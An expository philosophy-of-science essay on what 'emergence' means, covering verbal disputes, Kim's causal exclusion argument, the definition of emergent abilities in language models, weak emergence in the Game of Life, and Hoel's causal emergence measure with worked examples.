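This dispute also separates the two versions of the test. Yudkowsky usually looks for a difference in what people expect to observe, as in the hemlock example. Chalmers and his opponent expect to observe the same behaviour and the same brain activity, because people in the imagined world without consciousness would behave exactly as we do. So someone who required different observations might conclude that Chalmers and his opponent had nothing left to argue about. A commenter on *Taboo Your Words* noticed that the technique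 resembles verificationism, the view that a statement has meaning only if one can restate it in terms of what people can observe.

Chalmers thinks a dispute can be about more than a word even if both sides expect the same observations. He gives the example of a dispute over whether the number of odd digits among the first $10^{100}$ digits of pi is odd or even. This would normally be pointless to argue about, but one side would be right regardless of how anyone uses words. He thinks the same is true of disputes about consciousness, though those are obviously more worth having.

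### Can an emergent property cause anything?

Many emergentists go beyond Chalmers's definition and claim that emergent properties have causal powers of their own, and so change what happens at the micro level. Alexander thought that a property with no effects "might as well, and undoubtedly would in time be abolished". Kim argued in both his papers that the claim about causal powers leads to trouble.

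His argument is easier to follow with an example, in which a headache makes someone worry.

1. The headache ($M$) causes the worry ($M^*$).
2. The worry has a neural basis ($P^*$). Whenever $P^*$ occurs, so does the worry, whatever happened before. The headache can therefore cause the worry only by causing $P^*$.
3. The headache has a neural basis of its own ($P$). Since $P$ guarantees the headache and the headache brings about $P^*$, $P$ guarantees $P^*$.
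4. So $P$ already seems to be a sufficient cause of $P^*$, and the headache has nothing left to do.

The second step introduces downward causation, in which a higher-level property affects something at a lower level. Kim thinks we rely on this step in ordinary life. We take ibuprofen for pain because changing the state of the nervous system is the way to change the pain.

Kim rejects the reply that $P$ causes the headache, which then causes $P^*$, in a single chain. He argues that the headache occurs at the same time as its neural basis and depends on it, rather than following it as an effect follows a cause. If the headache is still a cause, then $P^*$ has two sufficient causes, like a window that two stones break at once. This would happen every time a mental event had a physical effect, which Kim finds very hard to believe. Kim mentions one philosopher who accepts it, Eugene Mills, and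 replies that emergent properties would then contribute nothing that a physical cause didn't also contribute.

Kim accepted that large things can affect small ones. A falling one-kilogram vase pushes air molecules aside, although no part of it weighs a kilogram. But the vase's mass is just the sum of its parts' masses, so the two are not competing causes. He saw a problem only with properties that nobody can reduce to the parts but that supposedly have new effects.

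The third step depends on what "guarantees" means. If it means that the laws of physics alone lead from $P$ to $P^*$, the headache is redundant. But $P$ could also guarantee $P^*$ only because $P$ always comes with a headache, which then brings about $P^*$ in a way that the laws of physics don't cover. Watson objects that Kim uses the idea of sufficiency in more than one way, and argues that downward causation doesn't have to involve widespread double causes.

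This answer contradicts what philosophers call physical closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If the headache makes a difference that the laws of physics don't cover, then someone who applied those laws perfectly to the brain would sometimes make wrong predictions. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, prefers the name "completeness", because "closure" suggests that physical effects have *only* physical causes, which is a much stronger claim.

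Emergentists who want experiences to have new effects therefore have good reason to deny completeness. Chalmers thinks they can do so coherently. He thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place for such effects, because on some interpretations a system follows one law until someone measures it and then another. But he doesn't know whether such effects exist, and he knows of no compelling evidence for them outside quantum mechanics. Whether they exist is a question about what neurons do, so measurements could in principle help to answer it, unlike the question about deducing what red looks like.

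In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away*, Block objects that Kim's argument may prove too much. If neurons make headaches redundant as causes, then molecules should make neurons redundant, and so on down to fundamental physics. Only the most basic particles and fields would then cause anything. Block takes this as a reason to reject the argument. Holubenko examined Block's objections in 2024 and concluded that none of them removes the contradictions Kim had found.

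Kim's account of reduction gives him a partial answer to Block. If a property is reducible, each instance of it has the same causal powers as whatever plays its role on that occasion, so it does not compete with the micro level. The temperature of a gas can therefore burst a balloon. This answer doesn't cover how a headache feels if, as Kim thought, that can't be reduced. How many properties outside the mind keep their causal powers then depends on how many are reducible, and Kim was more optimistic about that than many philosophers.

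People who think that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but bring no new powers can respond differently. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that two forms of emergence are possible in principle, although only the weak form is compatible with physicalism. According to Bennett, a weak emergentist who follows Wilson can say that an emergent property and its basis literally share some causal powers. Both can then cause something without causing it twice, much as a person and the person's hand can both lift a cup. Bennett thinks this solution has more drawbacks than it seems to. It also doesn't help anyone who wants consciousness to do something that neurons couldn't do without it.

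Kim and Chalmers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If "strongly emergent" means that nobody could deduce a property from the physical facts, both think that the feel of an experience probably qualifies. If it also means that the property has causal powers of its own, Kim's argument counts against such powers, and Chalmers leaves the question open. He considers the possibility that consciousness is a new fundamental quality with no physical effects. Chalmers remarked about downward causation, "I'm not sure to what extent we disagree".

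### Limits of the method

Barring a word works only if people have enough other words left to state their dispute. Suppose two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. Without "conscious", they can ask whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, or whether mice have experiences, but these are other ways of asking the same question. If they bar those phrases as well, they may be unable to state their disagreement, even though it remains. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks that "conscious", "ought" and "exist" may express concepts so basic that nobody can restate every dispute about them in simpler terms.

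The method can't show whether this has happened, because a verbal dispute also leaves the parties with nothing to say. They have to decide on other grounds whether their dispute is verbal, and their decision may depend on what they are arguing about. According to Chalmers, Daniel Dennett holds that once we know what a creature can distinguish and report, and what it can think about its own thoughts, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers thinks a real question remains.

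Subscripts don't resolve the disagreement about consciousness. Chalmers and Dennett could agree to call these abilities consciousness₁, and they would agree that a complete physical description entails them. But Chalmers would say that there is also a consciousness₂, the felt side of experience, and Dennett would deny that the term adds anything.

Even a restatement that sounds scientific can favor one side. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "auditory experience" with "That form of sensory processing, within the human brain", followed by some details about frequencies. That is good enough to settle Albert and Barry's argument about the tree. Chalmers could not accept it in a dispute about consciousness, because he thinks that a full description of this processing would not entail what it is like to hear something.

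"Emergent" is unlikely to be such a basic concept. The physicist and the philosopher could easily describe temperature without the word, and once they had, it was hard to see what was left for them to disagree about. But the phrases that replace it may need to be restated too. "Deducible in principle", for example, is imprecise unless we specify who is doing the deducing. A perfect reasoner who has seen red might be able to deduce something that a perfect reasoner who has never seen any colour could not. Watson therefore suggests asking which mental resources the reasoner would need.

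People can also bar the wrong word. In Yudkowsky's hemlock example, the contested word was "human", but a reader pointed out that "hemlock" names both a poisonous plant in the carrot family and a harmless conifer. Albert and Barry may expect different things because they have different drinks in mind, and discussing the word "human" would not help them notice. In arguments about emergence, people can likewise use words such as "parts", "physical" and "predict" with different meanings without noticing.

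Many disputes are only partly verbal. Suppose one person says that consciousness is emergent, meaning that no single neuron is conscious, and another says that it isn't, meaning that it follows from the physical facts. Once they explain what they mean, they may find that they agree about single neurons. But if the first person also thinks that consciousness doesn't follow from the physical facts, they still disagree about that. The dispute over emergent abilities in language models may also be only partly verbal.

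Agreement can be just as misleading. In *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, an episode of his podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll discusses the claim that consciousness is emergent and "not a new fundamental category". Chalmers also calls consciousness emergent, but means that it requires new fundamental laws. Someone who makes the claim Carroll discusses could agree with Chalmers that "consciousness is emergent", although they hold nearly opposite views about what the world contains. Nobody would think to apply the method here unless they already suspected a misunderstanding.

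Finally, the parties may refuse the restatement. The physicist and the philosopher could agree on everything about emergent₁ and emergent₂ and still insist that they disagree about which is *really* emergence. Chalmers answers that they may be asking how people use the word, which a linguist could find out, but that nothing else about temperature depends on the answer. If they object to the label "verbal", he is happy to replace it, and in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a later version of the paper, he suggests "schmerbal".

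Some writers think the remaining question matters more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the definition of emergence "a substantive question in itself". Billon and Vellozzo, in *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes*, argue that some long disputes are about the best way to understand a term, and that settling them can advance a theory. Disputes about which definition a word deserves therefore need separate treatment.

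Sometimes a party rejects a restatement simply because it is wrong. If someone had told Broad that by "emergent" he only meant "hard to calculate", he could rightly have replied that he meant impossible to deduce, however good the calculator. The next step would have been to use his own wording and look again for a disagreement.

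## What is the difference between a descriptive and a predictive definition?

Below, a *descriptive definition* of emergence means one that sorts observed cases into emergent and not emergent, but implies nothing about unobserved cases. A *predictive definition* means one whose conditions a researcher can check beforehand, and which then implies something about unobserved cases.

"Descriptive definition" and "predictive definition" do not seem to be standard terms. *Types and Forms of Emergence* takes a distinction between "descriptive" and "explanatory" emergence from a dictionary of philosophy, but that distinction separates kinds of emergence rather than definitions, according to whether the properties of the whole or its laws cannot be derived from the parts. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* comes closer, because it contrasts earlier descriptive definitions with its own normative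 one.

A physicist might call the loss of magnetism in a hot magnet emergent because a single spin has no critical temperature. This definition is descriptive because it groups the magnet with boiling water but doesn't predict how fast the magnetization shrinks near the critical temperature.

Now suppose the physicist calls a system "Ising-like" if it is three-dimensional, its parts interact only over short distances, and a single number, positive or negative, measures how ordered it is. The physicist can check these properties before measuring anything near the critical temperature. The theory of phase transitions implies that the order will shrink with the exponent 0.326, even in a material that nobody has tested. If careful measurements gave 0.5 instead, either the material wasn't Ising-like or the theory was wrong.

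The prediction comes from the theory, and the physicist uses the definition only to decide where to apply it. Physicists worked out in the early 1970s why such different systems share an exponent. Someone who had grouped the same materials in 1900 would have had no reason to expect them to share one. So whether a definition is predictive depends partly on what else people know.

### What a catalogue can and can't do

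The best-known definition in research on language models comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". This definition is descriptive, and Wei, Tay and colleagues used it to catalogue such abilities.

They sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models, by hand. In practice, they counted a task as emergent if models did about as well as random guessing up to a certain size, and clearly better above it. Sixty-seven tasks qualified. OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA was the first to clearly beat random guessing on 25 of these, and Google's PaLM was the first on the other 42. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks, and no model beat random guessing on 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the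 results were too noisy.

A catalogue like this can be used to compare how often different types of task are emergent. Only two of the five types with the highest share of emergent cases involved reasoning, though one might expect reasoning tasks to be emergent especially often. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from it.

The catalogue doesn't predict whether larger models will solve the 45 tasks that every model failed, such as sudoku. Wei and colleagues call these tasks candidates for future emergence, but no outcome could show their definition to be wrong, because sudoku would join the catalogue if a larger model solved it and stay out if none ever did.

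The Word in Context task, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, had already moved in this way. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than random guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or the way they had trained it. Then PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, beat random guessing. Nobody could have used the definition to predict that a larger model would be enough.

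### A gap in the best-known definition

Right after their definition, Wei and colleagues add that emergent abilities "would not have been directly predicted by extrapolating a scaling law". A scaling law describes how performance improves steadily as models grow, and extrapolating means extending the trend to larger models. In the abstract, they introduce this claim with "Thus", but it doesn't follow from the definition.

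Suppose, with invented figures, that a model counts as able to translate legal letters if it scores at least 50% on a test. A model with 1 billion parameters scores 20%, and every doubling in size adds 6 points. The score of a model with $N$ billion parameters is then

$$S(N) = 20 + 6\log_2 N$$

Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters score 26%, 32% and 38%. A researcher who has only these models can extend the trend and forecast that a model with 32 billion parameters will score 50%. If it does, the ability meets the definition, because it is absent from smaller models and present in a larger one, even though extrapolation predicted it.

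Wei and colleagues could reply that a model with 38% of the answers right doesn't entirely lack the ability. When they sorted the BIG-Bench tasks, they looked for models that did no better than chance. Their scores form a flat line, and extending that line predicts no improvement. Wei defends the claim this way in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. This argument is better, but it relies on the flat line, which the formal definition leaves out. It also shows only that one method of prediction fails with one kind of data.

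Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to someone learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. Jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose, for example, that the average jump improves by 5 centimetres a month, and individual jumps are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

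| Months of training | Average jump | Chance of clearing one metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 cm | almost 0% |
| 3 | 85 cm | 0.1% |
| 4 | 90 cm | 2% |
| 5 | 95 cm | 16% |
| 6 | 100 cm | 50% |
| 7 | 105 cm | 84% |
| 8 | 110 cm | 98% |

After three months, a coach who has recorded only successes and failures has a success rate of zero and no reason to expect a change, while one who has measured the height of each jump can forecast that half the jumps will succeed in the sixth month. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent sudden gains in language models' abilities have a similar explanation. The coach knows what to measure, but as Windows on Theory points out, people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it.

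The formal wording also leaves out suddenness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of professional basketball players, who have skills they lacked at age five. Those skills would fit the wording even though they came from many small improvements. Wei and colleagues clearly don't want to include such cases. They warn that all-or-nothing scoring may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they also wrote in an online discussion of their paper that many abilities "arise smoothly" and so are not emergent.

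Adding suddenness to the definition would not make the claim about prediction follow either. Water turns to steam abruptly at 100 °C, which is easy to predict, but an exchange rate can drift in small steps to a level that nobody foresaw.

Many readers add conditions that the definition leaves out. Berti and colleagues and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) both quote the definition and the claim about extrapolation as a single definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues for abilities that "appear suddenly". The difference matters when someone tests an emergence claim, because a successful forecast of the translation score would refute the claim that nobody could predict the ability, but not the claim that smaller models lacked it.

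Because the definition compares "smaller" and "larger" models, it gives a clear answer only within one model family. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not.

### Mentioning prediction and making predictions

A definition of emergence can mention unpredictability without helping anyone make predictions. The physicist Ross McKenzie collects several such definitions in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025). For example, the biologist Ernst Mayr defined emergence by new properties that "could not have been predicted from a knowledge of the lower-level components". Calling a property emergent in Mayr's sense describes what people could have foreseen, but it doesn't help them predict which property will appear next.

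McKenzie points out that "predict" has several senses. It can mean deducing a property from the parts alone, or foreseeing the property before anyone observed it. A third sense concerns chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome. Theorists foresaw topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surface but not inside, using simplified models rather than a full description of the atoms in a particular material. So topological insulators are not emergent if the word means that nobody foresaw them, but they may be if it means that nobody had deduced them from their parts. McKenzie avoids the problem by calling a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't.

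*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) concludes that predicting emergence is contradictory, because people connect emergence with surprise. This follows if surprise is part of the definition, since a correctly predicted behavior would then not count as emergent. Under McKenzie's definition, however, an engineer may know in advance that a swarm of robots will form a ring, and the ring is still emergent because no single robot forms it.

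Other authors make successful prediction a condition of emergence. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) requires a macro theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the micro description contains. *To be or not to be, but where?* (2024) requires properties that are new, and stable enough to feature in new predictions. Researchers who have found such a theory can apply it to new cases, as engineers use fluid dynamics to predict the flow in an unbuilt pipe. But they must find the theory before they know that a system qualifies, so they can't use the definition to predict which systems have one.

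### Unpredictable from what?

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that asking whether a property can be predicted makes no sense unless one says what information the prediction may start from.

One has to say what the parts are, as with the superconducting wire, and which facts about them the reasoner may use. If the reasoner may use the fact that hydrogen forms a clear liquid when it combines with oxygen in the right way, the clearness of water isn't emergent, and a similar fact would rule out emergence for any other property. If the reasoner has too few facts, even simple properties become emergent. For example, two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts when connected end to end and 1.5 volts when connected side by side, so someone who knows only the voltage of each battery can't predict the voltage of the pair.

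Whether a property counts as emergent under a predictive definition also depends on the available theory. If a wire connects pieces of copper and zinc that stand in sulphuric acid, a current flows through it. People who know the laws of batteries can predict the current, but knowledge of copper, zinc and acid alone is not enough. Hempel and Oppenheim applied this even to weight. Calculating the weight of a water molecule from its atoms requires the law that weights add up, which relativity shows is not exactly true.

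They therefore proposed to call a property emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a set of facts about those parts. The property is emergent if nobody can deduce it from those facts using that theory. On this account, people who call life emergent without further explanation mean that present-day physics and chemistry can't explain certain facts about organisms from their molecules. A better theory could make that claim false. The full statement, which names the theory, would remain true, but people would lose interest in it.

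Broad had said that chemists must study samples of silver chloride to learn its properties, because they would never find a general law that gave the properties of compounds. Hempel and Oppenheim criticized this view by citing Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used regularities among the known elements to describe an unknown element and several of its compounds. Another chemist discovered the element in 1886 and called it germanium. Mendeleev's success is good evidence against Broad's pessimism about general laws, but not against his main claim, because Mendeleev reasoned from similar elements and not from the parts of a germanium atom.

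Strong emergence also fits Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme if the theory used is complete and correct about the parts. A property that counts as emergent under that theory would always count as emergent. But nobody has such a theory, so nobody can check whether a property is strongly emergent by trying to deduce it from one.

The scheme also makes the claim about language models more exact: in 2022, nobody could predict certain abilities *by extending the trend in smaller models' scores on the same test*. These details matter because, as in the hurdle example, two coaches can watch the same athlete while only one has data from which the success is predictable. Wei and colleagues seem to have noticed this, since they wrote that nobody could predict the abilities "directly" or "simply" by extrapolation.

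### Definitions as proposals

A *normative definition* is a proposal for how people ought to use a word, regardless of how they use it now. Krakauer and colleagues offer one when they write that "emergence" in language models "should be reserved for" successful performance combined with new coarse-grained representations inside the network. Berti and colleagues call this framework "normative rather than purely descriptive".

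Krakauer and colleagues say that most papers on emergent abilities use the word to mean the sudden appearance of an ability, which is not how they define it. That would be a serious objection to a dictionary definition, but not to a proposed one, which is open to objection if it groups cases badly or people can't apply it. Berti and colleagues largely accept the proposed definition, but note that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue against it.

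Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that engineered systems meet part of their proposed criteria for emergence, since people can use these systems without tracking their microscopic details. Yet people rarely call them emergent, because someone designed them. Language models are also partly engineered. Krakauer and colleagues respond that when a system has learned from a complex environment, good performance is not enough, and anyone claiming emergence must also describe the system's internal mechanism.

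*Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* departs more openly from ordinary usage. Medical researchers had written of the "widespread emergence" of bird flu in Asian poultry in 2004. Under the paper's proposed definition, the original mutation was emergence, but the spread of the virus was only growth. Doctors have no reason to change how they talk, but the distinction could help someone studying where new properties come from.

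A normative definition can also be descriptive or predictive, because "normative" refers to what its author wants from other people, while "descriptive" and "predictive" refer to what one can do with the definition after accepting it.

### Four checks

Wei and colleagues' formal wording makes nearly every ability of a large model emergent, because some smaller model lacks it. A model with one or two parameters would do no better than chance at most tasks. Many of the 58 tasks with smoothly rising scores would probably qualify. Wei concedes that the definition is then true "in an uninteresting way", and mentions a suggestion to set a minimum size. That would help, but whether an ability counted as emergent would depend on the minimum. The ability to translate legal letters is emergent if the smallest model considered has 1 billion parameters, but not if it has 40 billion, because every model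 considered could then translate them.

Some definitions of emergence are circular. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* warns of writers who define emergence as self-organization and self-organization as the process that gives rise to emergence. Other cases are harder to spot. Wei and colleagues begin with a general definition, in which emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. This works if there is a separate test for "qualitative", but it is circular if people call a change qualitative only because something seems to have emerged.

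A definition of emergence based on surprise depends on the observer, since the same result may surprise one person and not another. The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho shows in *Defining emergence* that a mathematical definition can depend on the observer too. In his simplest version, a researcher trains models of increasing size and finds the two neighbouring sizes between which the score changes most. That change counts as emergence if it exceeds every other change by a chosen margin.

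Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 5%, 10% and 45%, so the two steps are 5 and 35 points. The second step counts as emergence with a margin of 20 points but not with a margin of 40. The researcher also has to choose the score and the spacing of the sizes. Cho therefore calls this kind of emergence "subjective". He prefers a stronger version, in which the result must hold under many reasonable changes to the scales, such as taking logarithms.

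In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) wants to define emergence without reference to an observer, and bases his account on systems that follow fixed rules but whose behaviour nobody can predict without simulating them. A definition that depends on someone's choices can still be useful if the person states them. Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, for example, is relative to a theory, but two people who agree on the theory, the parts and the permitted facts can check each other's deductions.

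Cho's simplest definition can't be applied in advance, because a later result can change whether an ability counts as emergent. The definition requires one step in score to exceed all the others by 20 points. Suppose the score rises 35 points between 10 and 100 billion parameters, which counts as emergence. If a model with 1,000 billion parameters then scores 90%, the latest step is 45 points, only 10 more than the step before. No step now meets the requirement, so the ability no longer counts as emergent, although nothing about the smaller models has changed. Wei and colleagues' definition also needs results from both small and large models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers build only large models. Those models would have the same abilities, but the researchers could not call the abilities emergent by this definition.

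A descriptive definition can still be a step towards a predictive one. Chemists sorted the known elements for decades before Mendeleev used the pattern in their properties to predict new ones. Wei and colleagues looked for a pattern in which types of task were emergent and found no clear trend.

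## Which definitions of emergence can be tested on a system?

Wei and colleagues could apply their definition using only test scores. Other definitions need a fuller description of a system's parts and the rules they follow, but people can often check by calculation whether a system meets them. One family of definitions depends on whether anybody can derive a macro state without simulating the system, a second on whether a few macro variables predict the system's behavior, and a third on whether a macro description carries more information about causes and effects than a micro one.

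### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called a macro state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the micro rules and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside, and the outcomes of any chance events. Simulating a system means applying its rules one step at a time, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one predicts. Deriving the macro state without going through these steps would show that it isn't weakly emergent.

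Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each living or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

A glider is a pattern of five living cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After working through four steps, anyone can calculate where it will be after four million if nothing gets in its way, so its position is not weakly emergent. The R pentomino also starts with five living cells, but it grows irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. Nobody could tell from the starting pattern whether it would grow forever. Simulation showed that it stabilizes after 1,103 steps and that the remaining cells, apart from escaped gliders, fit into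 a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts this limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

That verdict is correct only if no shortcut exists, and Bedau shows only that nobody knows of one. Under Lewes's rule, water is emergent until someone finds the right formula, but under Bedau's definition, the R pentomino isn't emergent if a shortcut exists, even one that nobody has found. Failed searches therefore can't prove that the R pentomino is emergent, though finding a shortcut would show that it isn't.

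Bedau does have a proof about the Game of Life as a whole. Conway showed that gliders and other patterns can be arranged into a general-purpose computer. No method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. But this doesn't show that any particular pattern is unpredictable, and gliders in the same world are easy to predict. The proof also isn't quite what Bedau needs, because it concerns questions that even simulation can't always answer. If a pattern never settles down, running it will never reveal that.

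"Simulation" is not entirely clear either. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that Bedau doesn't specify whether a simulation must be digital or could be analogue. A derivation can also be part simulation and part proof, as when someone runs the R pentomino for 600 steps and then proves what the remaining pieces will do. Weak emergence could therefore be treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation takes. Bedau allows for stricter and looser versions, including one that covers derivations that need no simulation but have more steps than any human could follow.

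Whether a property is weakly emergent also depends on the macro state. Bedau considers whether a pattern quickly produces a glider, which he defines roughly as producing one within a hundred steps that lasts for twelve. A grid full of living cells obviously doesn't, because every cell dies of overcrowding at the first step. For most random patterns, one has to run the game to find out. One of Bedau's random patterns produced a glider by step 26, while another had produced none by step 115. The same property can therefore be weakly emergent in one pattern and not in another.

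According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson and others object that a definition based on what people can derive is about knowledge rather than the world. Bedau replies that even a perfect calculator would have to simulate the system, because whether a derivation exists is a formal question. This is a good reply once the rules, the macro state and the meaning of "simulation" are fixed, but people still have to choose the macro state and what counts as simulation.

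Weakly emergent behaviour can be predictable. In Norman Packard's model of evolution, simulated agents search for food and pass on the genes that guide them, with random mutations. In runs with fixed mutation rates, gene pools went from hardly changing to changing constantly at rates of roughly 0.001 to 0.01, and populations did best just below this transition. Bedau and a colleague then let the mutation rate evolve and correctly predicted that it would move towards the transition. They also correctly predicted that the rate would rise sharply and later fall back when they scrambled all the food-finding genes at step 333,333. They based these predictions on other facts about whole populations, and Bedau thinks that nobody could derive this behaviour from the rules for single agents without a simulation.

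### When do a few variables count as a theory?

Physicists usually make this kind of prediction the test of emergence, as with the effective theory of fluids. Rizi describes the coarse-graining step as a many-to-one map. Leaving out time, one can write it as

$$F:(x_1,\dots,x_N)\mapsto(X_1,\dots,X_{N'}),\qquad N'<N$$

where the $x$'s are the micro variables and the $X$'s are the macro ones.

In the Ising model, each spin $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the magnetization is their average:

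$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

A hundred spins have about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible arrangements but only 101 possible values of the magnetization $m$. This reduction alone proves little, because any average loses detail. The magnetization also has to be useful for prediction.

In a large magnet that has settled at a steady temperature, the magnetization passes the test, because the temperature determines its strength. It can fail in a magnet that hasn't settled. For example, a flat grid of spins close to absolute zero might start as a checkerboard of up and down. Every spin disagrees with all four neighbours, so the pattern breaks up at once. The same grid might instead start with its left half pointing up and its right half pointing down. The spins along the boundary still agree with three of their four neighbours, so this pattern can last a long time. Both patterns start with $m=0$,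 so the magnetization isn't enough to tell which one is about to change.

One also has to say how accurate the predictions must be. Rizi gives the relative uncertainty in the temperature of a gas of $N$ particles as roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 10% for a hundred particles, 1% for ten thousand, and one part in a hundred billion for $10^{22}$. If the required accuracy is 1%, temperature describes ten thousand particles well enough but not a hundred.

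Rizi's example of herd immunity shows how a macro variable can fail to predict what a system does. If everyone in a population is equally likely to meet everyone else, an outbreak dies out once the immune fraction exceeds $1-1/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, $R_0$ is about 15, so the threshold is about 93%. In a real population, immunizing people with many contacts blocks more routes of transmission than immunizing the same number at random. Two towns with the same immune fraction can therefore have different outbreaks. Rizi suggests adding a second variable, the density of contacts between immune and susceptible people.

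Rizi acknowledges that there is no general recipe for finding good macro variables, so the burden of proof is the opposite of Bedau's. A researcher can show that something is emergent in Rizi's sense by producing one map that predicts well enough, but showing that it isn't emergent would require ruling out every map.

### What if the system has learned?

Krakauer and colleagues treat such a map as only the minimum. They add five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

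| Condition | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description | Many molecules that together behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces an organization that needs a new description | A magnet at its critical temperature |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation | A network that tracks the board in a game |
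| Novel bases | The system develops a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Filters in the visual system |
| Generalization | What the system acquired for one task also works for others | Spatial maps in the brain that also handle non-spatial data |

The list is less exact than Bedau's definition because it gives no rule for combining the conditions. A magnet meets the conditions on scaling and criticality, but the ones on compression and novel bases only make sense for a system that represents something. Two people could accept the whole list and still disagree about whether a system that meets one condition is emergent.

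The more important addition distinguishes two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, without anyone having designed or trained it to. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system absorbs structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Learning can adjust each part of such a system separately.

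Krakauer and colleagues don't accept good performance alone as evidence of emergence, because training may simply have programmed it in. A sudden improvement is also weak evidence. They compare it to a program that fails until someone adds the last control loop and then works perfectly. They ask for an internal mechanism in the form of a few variables that explain the network's behaviour without reference to its individual weights.

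Krakauer and colleagues apply this standard to double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They reject some researchers' proposal that this pattern is a sign of emergence, because simple methods such as fitting a straight line can also produce it. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a type of network used for image processing. In that work, the statistical structure of the network's weights also changed from one kind to another at the peak in the error.

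OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a less clear case. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study argued that this was a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues thought there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves. If researchers altered the representation and the moves stayed the same, that would count against emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, although the representation might still give outside observers a good summary of the network.

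Requiring internal evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't fully separate emergence from programming. Krakauer and colleagues count flocking and ant trails as emergent even though evolution shaped the birds and the ants, so training alone can't disqualify a system. They also give no measure of how much of a behaviour has to come from interactions between the parts.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed a numerical measure in 2013. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains it as a comparison between causal models of the same system. One puts the system into each of its $n$ states equally often and records which state comes next. The *effective information* is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one:

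$$EI=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

Here $p_i$ gives the probabilities of the next state after state $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of $p_i$ over all states, and $D_{KL}$ measures in bits how far $p_i$ is from that average. The result is high if each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low if the system moves at random or many states lead to the same one.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random, possibly the same one. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. On average, all four states are equally likely to come next, with a probability of 1/4 each. Choosing state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of three of them to 1/3, which gives $\log_2(4/3)=0.415$ bits. Choosing state 4 raises its probability to 1, which gives $\log_2 4=2$ bits. The average is

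$$EI=\frac{3\times0.415+2}{4}=0.81\text{ bits}$$

If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into a single macro state, the system has two states and always stays in the one it is in. Choosing each state equally often gives 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than the micro description gives, and Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. If more states join the random mixture, the micro figure falls towards zero while the macro figure stays at 1.

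The gain depends on merging the right states:

| Description of the system | Effective information |
|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.92 bits |
| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 bit |
| State 1 merged with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0.08 bits |

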